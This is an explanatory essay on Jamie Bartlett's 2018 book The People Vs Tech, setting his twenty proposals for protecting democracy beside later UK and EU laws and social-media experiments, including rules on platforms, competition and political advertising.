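# Jamie Bartlett's proposals for saving democracy from technology in The People Vs Tech

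## The book's argument and its twenty proposals

Ebury Press published Jamie Bartlett's short polemic *The People Vs Tech* in April 2018, a few weeks after newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Bartlett names six conditions that democracy depends on and argues that digital technology is weakening all of them. The book ends with an epilogue titled "20 Ideas to Save Democracy".

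Bartlett, a British journalist, joined the London think tank Demos in 2008 and founded its Centre for the Analysis of Social Media. The centre worked with machine-learning specialists at the University of Sussex on software for policy research. He began as an optimist and wrote pamphlets on how digital technology would revive a tired political system, but by 2018 he described his nervousness as "approaching mild panic". *The People Vs Tech* won the 2019 Transmission Prize and was longlisted for that year's Orwell Prize for Political Writing, according to Penguin's page for the book.

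### Two systems with different rules

The People Vs Tech argues that democracy and digital technology are mismatched. Bartlett uses "democracy" to mean the liberal, representative kind found in mature Western countries, and "technology" to mean the digital products of Silicon Valley: social media, big data, mobile devices and artificial intelligence. Democratic institutions date from an age of nation-states, hierarchies, deference and industrial economies. Digital technology works regardless of geography, has no centre, runs on data and grows through network effects (a service becomes more useful to each user as more people join it). Elections and parliaments work slowly and within borders, while a platform (an online service, such as a social network or search engine, that connects users with content, sellers or each other) can operate in a hundred countries without being accountable to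 any single electorate. Bartlett blames no individual for this, "not even Mark Zuckerberg".

Each of the six conditions, which he calls pillars, faces a threat of its own. James Ball (2018), who reviewed the book for the website UnHerd, paired them in much this way:

- Active citizens, who can make important moral judgements for themselves. The threat is big data and online nudges, which tempt people to let machines decide.
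- A shared culture, with a commonly agreed reality and a spirit of compromise. The threat is the filter bubble and the echo chamber, where people meet mostly their own opinions.
- Free elections that people trust. The threat is microtargeting (showing different messages to small groups of voters on the strength of data about them) and influence campaigns by automated accounts, or bots.
- Stakeholder equality, which means manageable inequality and a sizeable middle class. The threat is automation.
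- A competitive economy with civic freedom. The threat is the technology monopoly.
- Trust in an authority that can enforce the people's will and remains accountable to them. The threat is the dark web and cryptocurrency, which put activity beyond the law's reach.

Bartlett fears a "shell democracy" rather than a repeat of the 1930s, which he does not expect. Smart machines and a new elite of "progressive" but authoritarian technocrats would run it, and many people would prefer it because it would probably make them richer and safer than they are now. In an interview with the bookshop Unity Books, *Jamie Bartlett* (2018), he was asked for the most terrifying outcome and described a slow drift in which people keep excellent gadgets and a stable life and do not much mind the loss of freedom. This frightened him mostly because he found it plausible.

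Posada (2019), in *Review of "The People vs Tech"*, objected that Bartlett's forecast is speculation without proof. The objection seems fair, since Bartlett extrapolates from a trend and offers little evidence that it will continue. It applies less to his remedies, most of which would make sense even in a democracy with milder troubles. Ball read the book more generously, as a warning about what societies should not allow the internet to become.

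Bartlett's remedies also reflect his beliefs that democracies are in a technological arms race with Russia and China that they need to win, and that the same technology could do a great deal of good under democratic control. The epilogue therefore proposes habits, taxes and rules rather than destroying the technology.

### The list

The list comes from readers' accounts of the epilogue, not the epilogue itself. The fullest are two reviews on the Goodreads page for *The People Vs Tech*. Babak Fakhamzadeh's, from July 2018, lists all twenty proposals by pillar. Another, posted by Daniel in January 2019, gives more detail but lists only nineteen, apparently because he combined the two about paying for services. The published reviews mention about half of the twenty between them and contradict none.

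| Pillar | Proposal | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Active citizens | Form your own opinions and do not let apps form them | Citizens |
| | Resist distraction; switch the phone off sometimes | Citizens |
| | Replace the attention economy with one that serves human value | Companies |
| Shared culture | Get out of your echo chamber and read opposing views | Citizens |
| | Teach critical thinking | State |
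| | Police the algorithms | State |
| | Break the advertising model | Citizens and companies |
| Free elections | Bring campaign law up to date | State |
| | Make election day a public holiday | State |
| | Watch for bots and fight them | Companies and outside monitors |
| Stakeholder equality | Spread the wealth to keep a middle class | State |
| | Tax robots | State |
| | Build a safety net around education and training | State |
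| | Strengthen workers' rights | State |
| Competitive economy and civic freedom | Pay for online services | Citizens |
| | Widen antitrust law | State |
| | Regulate AI | State |
| Trust in authority | Give the police more powers, with more transparency | State |
| | Regulate Bitcoin | State |
| | Use new technologies carefully in government | State |

Thirteen of the twenty proposals need state action, and only four are for citizens alone. This is an odd balance, given that Bartlett said in an interview with Culture Trip, *The People vs Tech*, that responsibility lay with companies and governments but with "citizens above all", and that he had written the book for citizens.

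The proposals' short titles leave out some details. The Earthbound Report's *Book review* (2019) mentions user-owned browsers and search engines. The Herald highlights a "principle of charity", by which Bartlett means that people should stop demonising those who disagree with them online.

### Wealth, robots, training and work

The four proposals on equality rest on a forecast about jobs. Seidler explains in *Book Review* that, in Bartlett's view, artificial intelligence threatens "routine cognitive" work, which is largely middle-class. In this forecast, machines take no share of the profits, unions weaken, and earnings move towards the owners of capital. Bartlett adds that people in more unequal societies trust each other less and start fewer businesses. Fakhamzadeh's summary describes a "barbell" economy, heavy at both ends and thin in the middle, in which the state's tax base shrinks with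 the middle class.

According to Daniel, Bartlett wants big government to spread the wealth through heavy public investment in retraining and in emerging industries such as biotechnology and climate adaptation, publicly owned ride-hailing apps that pay their profits to the drivers, and a driverless transport network that the state builds and owns. Another Goodreads reviewer, Anna, also lists more progressive taxation. Neither the UK nor the EU has legislated for anything like this programme. The nearest measure in both is a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational groups, which raises revenue but doesn't give workers a stake in anything. Bartlett does not think a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is workable, but Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that a British minister, Jason Stockwood, had since called for one to cushion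 job losses from AI.

The robot tax is older than the book. Mahroum (2018), in *The AI Debate We Need*, credits it to Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, and names Bill Gates as a later supporter. The economist Robert Shiller, whom Mahroum also cites, thought it worth considering because automation imposes costs on people outside the firm that automates. Beer, in *The People Vs Tech by Jamie Bartlett*, judged that such a tax looked unenforceable, but he does not explain why. One difficulty is that a tax office could count driverless lorries but would struggle to measure how much of a clerk's job a piece of software has taken over, or to stop a firm from calling its robot a tool. The European Parliament left the tax out of its resolution on robotics in February 2017, and neither the EU nor the UK levies one today.

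Beer was much more favourable to the training proposal. According to Daniel's summary, Bartlett's "Universal Training Income" would give people free credits for courses, so that workers whose occupations disappear can train for others. Britain's Lifelong Learning Entitlement, for courses from January 2027, is similar in scope, but it offers adults loans for up to four years of study instead of free credits. The EU has only a 2022 recommendation that member states set up individual learning accounts.

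On workers' rights, the summaries mention enforcing the minimum wage, protecting gig workers (who take jobs one at a time through an app) and, in Anna's version, unions for gig workers. The law has moved a good way towards these proposals. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law, a gig worker counts as an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform can prove otherwise. The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for guaranteed hours for people on zero-hours contracts and makes it easier for unions to enter workplaces and win recognition, but it does not settle whether gig workers are employees.

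### Police, Bitcoin and the state's own machines

The last three proposals address what Bartlett calls crypto-anarchy. The Dublin Review of Books' *Reclaiming Democracy* (2018) describes it as a philosophy that aims to weaken the state through encryption. Its followers want "immutable technology" rather than elected governments to determine people's rights. Seidler reports Bartlett's reply that coercion is sometimes needed to enforce laws that express the popular will and to protect fundamental rights, and that a person who escapes the state also escapes obligations to others.

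Bartlett proposes more money and wider powers for the police to deal with digital crime, along with transparency and, in Daniel's summary, citizens' involvement in oversight on a British model. Ball found the underlying worry a "tough sell", since Bartlett also warns of the internet's enormous capacity for surveillance, which had helped the police to close most of the big drug markets on the dark web. If Ball is right, the oversight matters more than the wider powers. British law already provided for both before the book appeared. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the authorities intercept communications and hack devices, and requires a judge to approve the most intrusive warrants. Parliament widened these powers in 2024.

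Regulating Bitcoin is harder, because no company issues it and no single operator can switch it off. According to the Earthbound Report, the proposal includes new tax rules for cryptocurrencies. On 22 May 2018, Bartlett gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Communications for its inquiry into internet regulation, *The internet* (2018). He said he was "struggling greatly" with blockchain, the shared and tamper-resistant ledger on which Bitcoin runs, and saw no easy answer. As a first step, he suggested rules for initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling new digital tokens. He told the peers that most blockchain firms wanted to stay within the law but did not know what the law was.

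The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, in full effect since December 2024, requires firms that trade or hold cryptocurrency for customers to have a licence, and most companies that offer new tokens to the public to publish a disclosure document. A comparable British regime is due to start in October 2027. Since January 2026, exchanges in the EU and Britain have also had to collect data on their customers' transactions for the tax authorities. These rules apply to the businesses around Bitcoin but don't change how its ledger works, and two people who trade directly with each other can still avoid most of them.

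The twentieth proposal is for the state to use technology itself. Daniel lists AI for better administration and a blockchain on which citizens could follow public spending; Seidler mentions medical records. Bartlett told Unity Books that the best outcome of the contest would be a democracy that uses technology to bring in new voices and new forms of representation, since politics had "barely changed one jot" while shopping, music and travel had. No UK or EU law obliges a government to do any of this. UK government policy, though not statute, expects central departments to publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public.

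### Verdicts on the list

Ball thought the proposals were the best part of the book. He found them convincing, attributed their quality to Bartlett's years in a think tank, and credited them with turning what might have been a "whine" into a call for action. Emily Bell, who reviewed the book for the Guardian, considered remedies of this sort only half thought through. Posada, who quoted Bell's line about male technology writers who go from "techno-optimist to techno-sceptic to techno-panicker", objected that the remedies come as an abridged list at the very back. Posada also found it unclear whom they are for, since most readers cannot spread wealth across a social class or revise media law.

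Bartlett partly conceded the point, telling the Lords that the words "how we save it" are in brackets in his subtitle, "so it is almost an afterthought, unfortunately".

The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to because they fit different proposals. Ball's example of a proposal that would be easy to enact is a public database of parties' election advertising, which specifies who must publish, what, and when, whereas "Spread the wealth" specifies none of these. The proposals on workers' rights and Bitcoin gave legislators a definite class of worker and a definite class of firm to work on, and of the seven proposals above, these two have the clearest counterparts in law. The robot tax fits Bell's description best. Beer thought the individual actions were the richest part of the epilogue, and Baboulias warned in the Spectator that none of the twenty proposals would happen without readers'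 active engagement.

A deeper difficulty is that the proposals depend on governments that technology may be weakening. In a Goodreads review written after a second reading, Radhika Roy found it utopian to rely on governments for rescue after so many pages on how technology destroys their authority. Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall put much the same problem to Bartlett in person at the House of Lords. She said that if digital technology is undermining the democratic process that has to produce the regulation, the result is a vicious spiral. She asked whether there was a less despairing way to think about it, and Bartlett asked if he could reply in writing.

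## What users can change, the advertising model and competition law

Bartlett told Culture Trip that citizens had collectively built the technology monopolies by using them. In his book he therefore asks people to form their own opinions, resist distraction, leave their echo chambers and pay for the services they use. He added in the interview that they could raise their privacy settings and spread their business across several companies. Researchers have since tested some of these habits by paying thousands of people to adopt them.

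### Owning your opinion

The first of these proposals came after Bartlett changed his mind. Before the 2015 general election, Demos helped design the method behind Verto, an app meant to show voters where the parties stood on different issues. Bartlett thought it was a brilliant idea at the time. By 2018, he believed that such apps were convenient but would weaken people's critical faculties over time, and he wanted to "ditch them all", according to a passage reviewers quote on Goodreads. By then, five million people had consulted a similar app, iSideWith, about how to vote.

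Bartlett's underlying concern is what he calls the "moral singularity", the point at which people start to hand substantial moral and political reasoning to machines. He argues that voters are bad at knowing even their own preferences, and that a machine with enough data could often make better practical decisions. People would rely on it more and practise their own reasoning less, until they could no longer easily tell whether its advice was good. Democracy would then look like "an inefficient way to make consistently bad choices". Seidler highlights another cause, which is that people who fear permanent public disapproval stop trying out controversial opinions online, and so never develop or test them.

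Tucker, a Goodreads reviewer, argued that someone who hands over a decision because they judge the machine to be better at it is still using moral judgement, and abdicates only when they can no longer explain why they trust it. If the machine really is better, it might be wrong to insist on deciding for oneself. The disagreement is about what voting is for. If elections exist to find the right answer, the moral singularity would be progress. Bartlett's objection depends on the view that citizens should govern themselves even when they do it badly.

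This is now a practical matter because anyone can ask a chatbot whom to vote for. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers before the Netherlands' election of October 2025. In 56 per cent of cases they put one of the same two parties first, whatever views the tester entered. An app like Verto at least uses a fixed set of questions and party positions, which outsiders can check.

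Bartlett's own advice has softened. His publisher says *How to Talk to AI* (Bartlett, 2026) shows readers how to stay in control of chatbots, which is milder advice than giving them up.

### Testing the habits

Bartlett told Unity Books that people should train their attention as they train their bodies, by spending time with the phone off and reading with it in another room. He called this "part of your duty as a citizen", because a population that cannot concentrate becomes more irritable and more open to simplistic answers. He seems to have followed his own advice. Bektimirova, a student who reported on his talk at the London School of Economics, noted that he was in the middle of a 36-hour break from Twitter.

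One trial supports the claim about attention. Researchers asked 467 adults to block all mobile internet access on their phones for two weeks. Their attention on one standard test improved as if they had become ten years younger, according to AARP, the American association for older people. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* reports that only 57 per cent installed the blocking app and only a quarter lasted the full two weeks. Bartlett's further claim, that poor concentration leads to populism, remains a conjecture.

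The evidence on mood is weaker still. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a trial during the 2022 French presidential election. It pooled the trial's results with those of earlier studies and estimated that leaving Facebook raised well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a very small shift compared with how widely people's scores are spread. Another pooled analysis, described in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction.

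For democracy, the more telling experiments are those that measured political effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the United States. They paid a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The long break from Facebook had these effects:

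- Political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations, mostly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Turnout did not measurably change.
- Knowledge of recent news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. People may have become slightly better at recognising false stories, but that result was not statistically significant.
- Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.031 standard deviations, which was also too little to distinguish from chance. For comparison, such hostility has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978.

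These results are awkward for someone who wants both calmer politics and more active citizens. People spent about eight minutes a day more on other social apps and only one minute more on news apps. An earlier trial by Allcott and three colleagues, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), gives Bartlett more support. People who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections became less polarised in their views on political issues, by about 0.1 standard deviations, though they too knew less of the news. The later team suggests that a presidential election may have surrounded people with so much politics that leaving one platform made little difference.

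The simple advice to escape the echo chamber has fared no better. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4 per cent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7 per cent from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 people, the researchers then reduced like-minded content in the treatment group's feeds for three months around the 2020 election, to 36.2 per cent against 53.7 per cent in the control group. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, and the team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Content from neither side replaced most of the like-minded content, so participants saw only a little more from their opponents.

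Bartlett would perhaps not have been surprised, because weeks after the book came out he told the Lords' Select Committee on Communications that the filter bubble was "not entirely my experience, looking at the research base". He said people online see plenty of opposing views, but in a sharp and hurried form that makes them disagree more and suspect each other's motives. This account fits his "principle of charity" much better than it fits the instruction to read the other side.

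Smaller changes, such as choosing which accounts to follow, look more promising than leaving social media. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants, in which researchers gave users of Twitter, now X, an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. These users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5 per cent compared with the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* reports an experiment with 3,395 people in France and Germany, in which the treatment group followed two reliable news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. That group became better informed and trusted news more.

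All these trials change the habits of scattered individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. This limit works in Bartlett's favour, because he is worried about what happens to a whole society. Even the two-week trial that Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries, will compare individuals.

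A more basic problem is whether enough people would do it. Walker (2019), in *The Era of Manipulation*, called Bartlett's advice to individuals excellent but wondered how much of the burden ordinary people could carry, given the "insane torrent" of information that Bartlett himself describes. Walker, a vice-president at the National Endowment for Democracy in Washington, preferred the proposals that would change the structures delivering that information. The trials support his doubt. Bartlett asks people to leave without payment, but even when Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, only about one in two hundred agreed to take part and to leave for money.

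### The advertising model and addictive design

Bartlett traces much of the trouble to the advertising model, in which a company gives a service away and uses data about its users to sell targeted advertising. The longer people spend on the site, the more data the company collects, so it always has a reason to make the site hard to leave. He told the Lords that this came from the "underlying driving logic" of how platforms make money, not from a malicious plan.

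If so, paying for a service should remove the motive. Robert Colvile, director of the Centre for Policy Studies, a free-market think tank, gave evidence alongside Bartlett and doubted that many people would want to pay. He said privacy for £10 a month was a very different proposition from privacy for nothing. When Bartlett remarked that a high proportion of people say they do not trust or like Facebook, Colvile agreed but replied that no one was giving it up, even after a lot of bad publicity. People can distrust a network and still stay, because someone who leaves on their own loses their contacts and changes little.

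Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, now offers a paid option. It began selling ad-free subscriptions in the EU in November 2023, at €9.99 a month on the web, and in Britain in 2025, from £2.99. It did so under pressure from data protection law rather than from customers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect three days after Bartlett praised it to the Lords as "a good piece of legislation", requires a legal ground for any use of personal data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not justify personalised advertising without users' consent, and Meta responded by asking them to consent or pay. Britain kept the GDPR's rules in its own law after Brexit, as Bartlett had recommended. The campaigner Tanya O'Carroll sued Meta there for ignoring her objection to targeted advertising, and in March 2025 the company settled and agreed to stop targeting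 her.

None of this breaks the advertising model. The law still lets a company sell advertising targeted at everyone who agrees to it, and most people would rather agree than pay. Subscribers also get much the same feed as everyone else, designed to hold the attention of people who did not subscribe. And if privacy has a price, poorer people will have less of it, which is hard to reconcile with Bartlett's concern for equality.

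Bartlett was surprisingly mild about addictive design. He told the Lords that the state should not dictate how companies design their platforms and should at least try self-regulation first. He suggested an ethical body that companies would join, with "something like a fair trade stamp" for services not built to be as addictive as possible. The default settings on these services might remind users that they had been online for an hour and offer them a break. Government would encourage the scheme and keep legislation in reserve, as it had with the alcohol industry. Colvile objected that nobody tells Tesco where to put its vegetables. The Bishop of Chelmsford replied that society does make decisions about sweets beside the till.

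The law has since moved toward the bishop's position, at least for children. Under Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which companies have had to follow since September 2021, services should give under-18s high privacy settings by default and should not nudge them into weakening those settings. Bartlett had called default settings one of the most powerful levers, but when the peers asked whether to legislate on them, he could not decide. The GDPR already generally required companies to process, by default, only the data they need for each purpose. In 2026 the UK government also consulted on restricting features such as infinite scrolling for children.

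In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design, including its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed, breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how platforms handle content and risk. It also considered TikTok's screen-time reminders, which are very nearly the remedy Bartlett proposed, too easy to dismiss to do much good. The Commission's work programme lists a Digital Fairness Act for the end of 2026, intended to deal with addictive design through consumer law. No voluntary stamp of the kind Bartlett described has become an industry standard.

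### Monopoly without higher prices

Competition authorities have traditionally asked whether a dominant company harms consumers, above all by raising prices. Bartlett thinks this test is inadequate when the service is free or getting cheaper. He told the Lords that over the next ten years the technology monopolies would be "brilliant for consumer welfare but not for the health of democracy". According to Fakhamzadeh's summary on Goodreads, his concern is that a company that owns the place where people exchange ideas can decide the terms on which they meet and organise, without answering to them. It can also rally its users to promote its interests in what looks like a grassroots movement. Eventually it does not need to lobby, because people can no longer imagine a world without it.

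He nevertheless thought it misguided to break such companies up. He told the peers that Google is good because of the amount of data it has, and that two halves of Google would each work less well. This is the weakest part of his case, because he defends keeping Google whole on the grounds that it is useful to consumers, just after arguing that usefulness to consumers is the wrong measure. If the danger to democracy is as grave as he believes, a somewhat worse search engine might be worth accepting.

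Seidler reports that Bartlett would instead measure a company's power, data and control of public space, and limit companies that have too much of them. He mentioned three possible measures to the Lords: a company's share of a narrow market such as online advertising, the proportion of data it holds on users, and its spread across different industries. He admitted that no one had the answer.

European law was already moving in this direction. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining data from its various services and from other websites without users' consent. It treated the practice as an abuse of market power, although Facebook charged users nothing. Two newer laws, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 and Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, go beyond single cases by setting rules for the largest companies in advance. The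 Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the British act.

| | Digital Markets Act | UK Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Gatekeepers", chiefly by size: €7.5 billion in yearly European turnover or a market value of €75 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | Large firms with "strategic market status": the CMA must find substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity |
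| Duties | One list for all gatekeepers | Requirements that the CMA writes for each firm |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, 20 per cent for repeat offences | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| First designations | Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft, September 2023 | Google for search, Apple and Google for mobile platforms, October 2025 |

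The DMA forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data across their services without consent, which turns the German order into a general rule. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above rivals' in search results, and must let users take their data elsewhere and open their messaging services to competitors that ask. This would make it easier to follow Bartlett's advice to spread one's business among different companies, since users could leave a dominant service and keep their contacts and data.

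The first fines came in April 2025. Apple was fined €500 million for preventing app developers from freely steering customers to cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta was fined €200 million because it made users choose between consent and payment, without offering an equivalent service that used less of their data. Meta then agreed to offer EU users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. The decision probably changed the advertising model more than any number of subscribers could, though it did not end it. In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with rivals, which would extend the advantage Bartlett describes to them without breaking up the company.

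The European Commission also raised the possibility of splitting Google under ordinary competition law. In September 2025, it fined the company €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising technology and gave the preliminary view that only selling part of that business would end the conflict of interest. Bartlett's objection has little force against such a sale, because it would leave the search engine and its data intact.

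Britain started later and has moved more cautiously. Designation allows the CMA to impose requirements on a company without finding that it did wrong, and companies that break those requirements face fines. In January 2026 the CMA proposed its first requirements for Google's search business, including fair ranking, screens that offer users a choice of search engine, and a right for publishers to keep their material out of Google's AI summaries. The designations of October 2025 did not cover social networks, the companies that most obviously control public space.

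The laws do fairly well on two of Bartlett's three measures, power and data. Neither regulator has to show that prices have risen before it acts, and the DMA's thresholds are based on user numbers as well as money. The laws leave out his third measure, control of public space. The DMA is meant to keep markets fair and open to competitors, and the British Act is meant to protect competition and the interests of users, but neither makes harm to democracy a ground for designating a company.

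Lawmakers already know how to write such a test. Lord Gordon of Strathblane reminded Bartlett's panel that public-interest rules apply when a newspaper group grows too large. British ministers can intervene in a media merger to protect the plurality of the press, and since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required member states to assess how media mergers would affect pluralism and editorial independence. But these rules apply when companies merge, so they don't cover a platform that builds its audience without merging.

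## Political advertising, election law and civic education

Parliament wrote most of British election law for leaflets, posters and broadcasts, which leaves a gap much like the one in the media merger rules. Bartlett's remedy, the most concrete of his twenty proposals, is to make parties publish databases covering "every data point, advert and targeting technique" in their election campaigns (quoted from the book by Ball).

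In his interview with Culture Trip, Bartlett said that the party would list, for each advert, whom it targeted, on what basis it chose them and what specific message each group saw. He expected the register to be "the world's longest Excel spreadsheet ever" and added that the country would need journalists who could make sense of it. Outsiders could check whether a party had complied by collecting adverts from volunteers' screens and looking for each one in the register.

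His main reason is that microtargeting breaks up the common debate. When a party makes a promise on a poster, its rivals, reporters and unsympathetic voters can all see it and attack it. Nobody else can answer a private message sent to each voter, and voters can't easily hold the party to a promise that only some of them received. His second reason, given in the interview, was that many people no longer trusted the results of the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election.

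Neither reason depends on microtargeting being very persuasive, and its power is uncertain. Bartlett argued that Trump's online campaign could have been decisive, since the result would have changed if 55,000 votes across three states had been different. Ball thought this was a stretch and noted that Cambridge Analytica's earlier work for Ted Cruz, one of Trump's Republican rivals, had been "wildly ineffective". Rothut and Naderer cite early evidence that people who see a party's online adverts more often become more likely to vote for it, particularly if they know little about politics or online privacy.

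As worded, the proposal binds parties but not the platforms or the outside groups that campaign alongside parties. It would not cover Facebook's "I voted" button, one of Bartlett's own examples, which may have raised turnout by about 340,000 in the 2010 American congressional elections. Bartlett feared that a company could show such a button only to one side's supporters. A party could also disclose whom it asked a platform to reach, but only the platform knows who saw the advert. And "every data point" cannot be meant literally, since a party that published what it held on each voter would breach those voters' privacy. A workable law would require parties to disclose categories of data, such as age, postcode or past donations.

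### Imprints and voluntary archives

Britain has enacted a much smaller measure, the digital imprint. This is a label on online campaign material that gives the name and address of the promoter and of anyone on whose behalf the promoter is acting. The Elections Act 2022 introduced imprints across the UK from November 2023. Scotland had already required them for its 2014 independence referendum and, since 2020, for devolved elections, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026). Every paid political advert needs an imprint, but unpaid posts need one only if they come from parties, candidates or certain other campaigners. Imprints don't show voters why a party targeted them or what it is telling other people.

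The penalties are small. The Electoral Commission, which oversees party finance and campaign rules, recently fined Reform UK £2,187.50 for leaving imprints off campaign material. Jeffrey (2026), in *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?*, compared this with the £72 million the party had just received. Bartlett told Culture Trip that the Commission checks the accuracy of parties' adverts and that the same checks should apply online, but checking accuracy is not the Commission's job, even for leaflets.

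Most of what the British public can learn about targeting comes from ad libraries, which are public archives of adverts that some platforms run voluntarily. In *The Representation of the People Bill, the Rycroft Review and the future*, Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising, rates Meta's library as quite good because people can search it and find data on spending and targeting. The group finds that Google's has fewer adverts and is hard to search, and that Snap provides little more than a spreadsheet. TikTok does not accept political adverts.

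The fact-checking charity Full Fact points out in its *Second reading briefing* that no British law makes the companies publish any of this. The Electoral Commission has recommended ad libraries since 2018, the year of Bartlett's book, and four other official bodies made similar recommendations between 2019 and 2021. One was the House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee, whose report *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020) made 45 recommendations that overlap a good deal with Bartlett's list. They include imprints, advert libraries, audits of algorithms and lifelong digital education. Ball had thought the register would be easy to enact. After eight years of such recommendations, the obstacle doesn't seem to be a lack of ideas about what the law should require.

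### The European rules

The EU has gone further than Bartlett asked. Its *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) took full effect on 10 October 2025. It covers political adverts in any medium that appear in the EU, wherever the sponsor is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) explains. Each advert must carry a clear label and lead the reader to a fuller notice. According to the European Commission, these must show who paid, how much the advert cost and any specific audience the advertiser targeted.

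The regulation also restricts targeting, which Bartlett's register would not. Online advertisers may use personal data to choose their audience only if the data came from those people and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Advertisers may not build profiles from sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, or target people who are at least a year below voting age.

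Online adverts also have to go into a European repository and stay there for seven years after they last ran. The European Commission launched a pilot version on 12 October 2026, a year after the law took full effect. During that year, the public had to rely heavily on advertisers' own reports. A researcher writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, tracked 65 campaigns in the Dutch election of October 2025 and found that only 43 reported which media they had used.

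The Digital Services Act requires a broader repository, in which the largest platforms and search engines must archive all their adverts, political or not, for a year after each one last appears. Each entry must name the advertiser and the payer and give the main targeting criteria and the number of people reached, but it need not give the price.

### An invented campaign

Suppose a party makes 40 versions of an advert and shows them to 12 audiences. One version promises young renters in a city thousands of new homes on its outskirts, while another promises homeowners there that the fields will stay as they are.

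| What the public could learn | Bartlett's register | UK imprint | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind the advert | Yes | Yes | Yes, including who controls the sponsor |
| That 39 other versions exist | Yes | No | Yes, through the repository |
| How the party defined its 12 audiences | Yes | No | Yes, including the kinds of data used |
| Which audience got which version | Yes | No | Yes, advert by advert |
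| What each version cost | Not in his wording | No | Yes |
| How many people saw it | Not in his wording | No | Yes |

Bartlett's register would let a local reporter compare the two promises and ask the candidate which one was true, but only if the party had to publish during the campaign. His wording sets no deadline, and a database that appeared a month after the vote would be too late to help voters choose. With only the imprint, the renter and the homeowner would each see the party's name and address but not the other's advert, although the reporter might find both in Meta's voluntary library.

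Under the EU rules the reporter could again find both, but the party would struggle to run this campaign. It would need explicit consent from the people in any audience it built with personal data, and it couldn't buy the adverts from Meta or Google, which no longer sell political advertising in the EU.

### After Meta and Google left

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and Meta followed in July 2025. Both had stopped selling the adverts by the time the regulation took full effect. The companies blamed complexity and legal uncertainty, but Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* argues that they left because their advertising systems were not built to keep the records the law demands, and leaving was easier than rebuilding them.

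An opinion article in Euronews (2025) pointed out that charities and think tanks, like parties and candidates, lost their personalised adverts on the two companies' services, and not only at election time, because the definition of political advertising also covers attempts to influence legislation. Pulse-Z puts the lost spending at about €87 million a year and reports that much of the activity moved to unpaid posts and influencers. A campaign cannot control who sees an unpaid post. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* gives the example of a local politician in Paris whose posts are shown to voters in Perpignan, perhaps a week after the election.

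Observers disagree about who gained. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the loss of adverts probably helped shape the result of the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, because Germany's mainstream parties had used Meta and Google much more than the far right had. That is plausible, but past spending does not show how many votes the missing adverts would have won. In Hungary, some people had feared that opposition parties would find it harder to campaign. A University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026) reports that deepfake videos attacking opposition candidates flooded the platforms before the 2026 election, some of them as Facebook adverts that got round the ban. Even so, journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz judged that the shutdown had done more good than harm.

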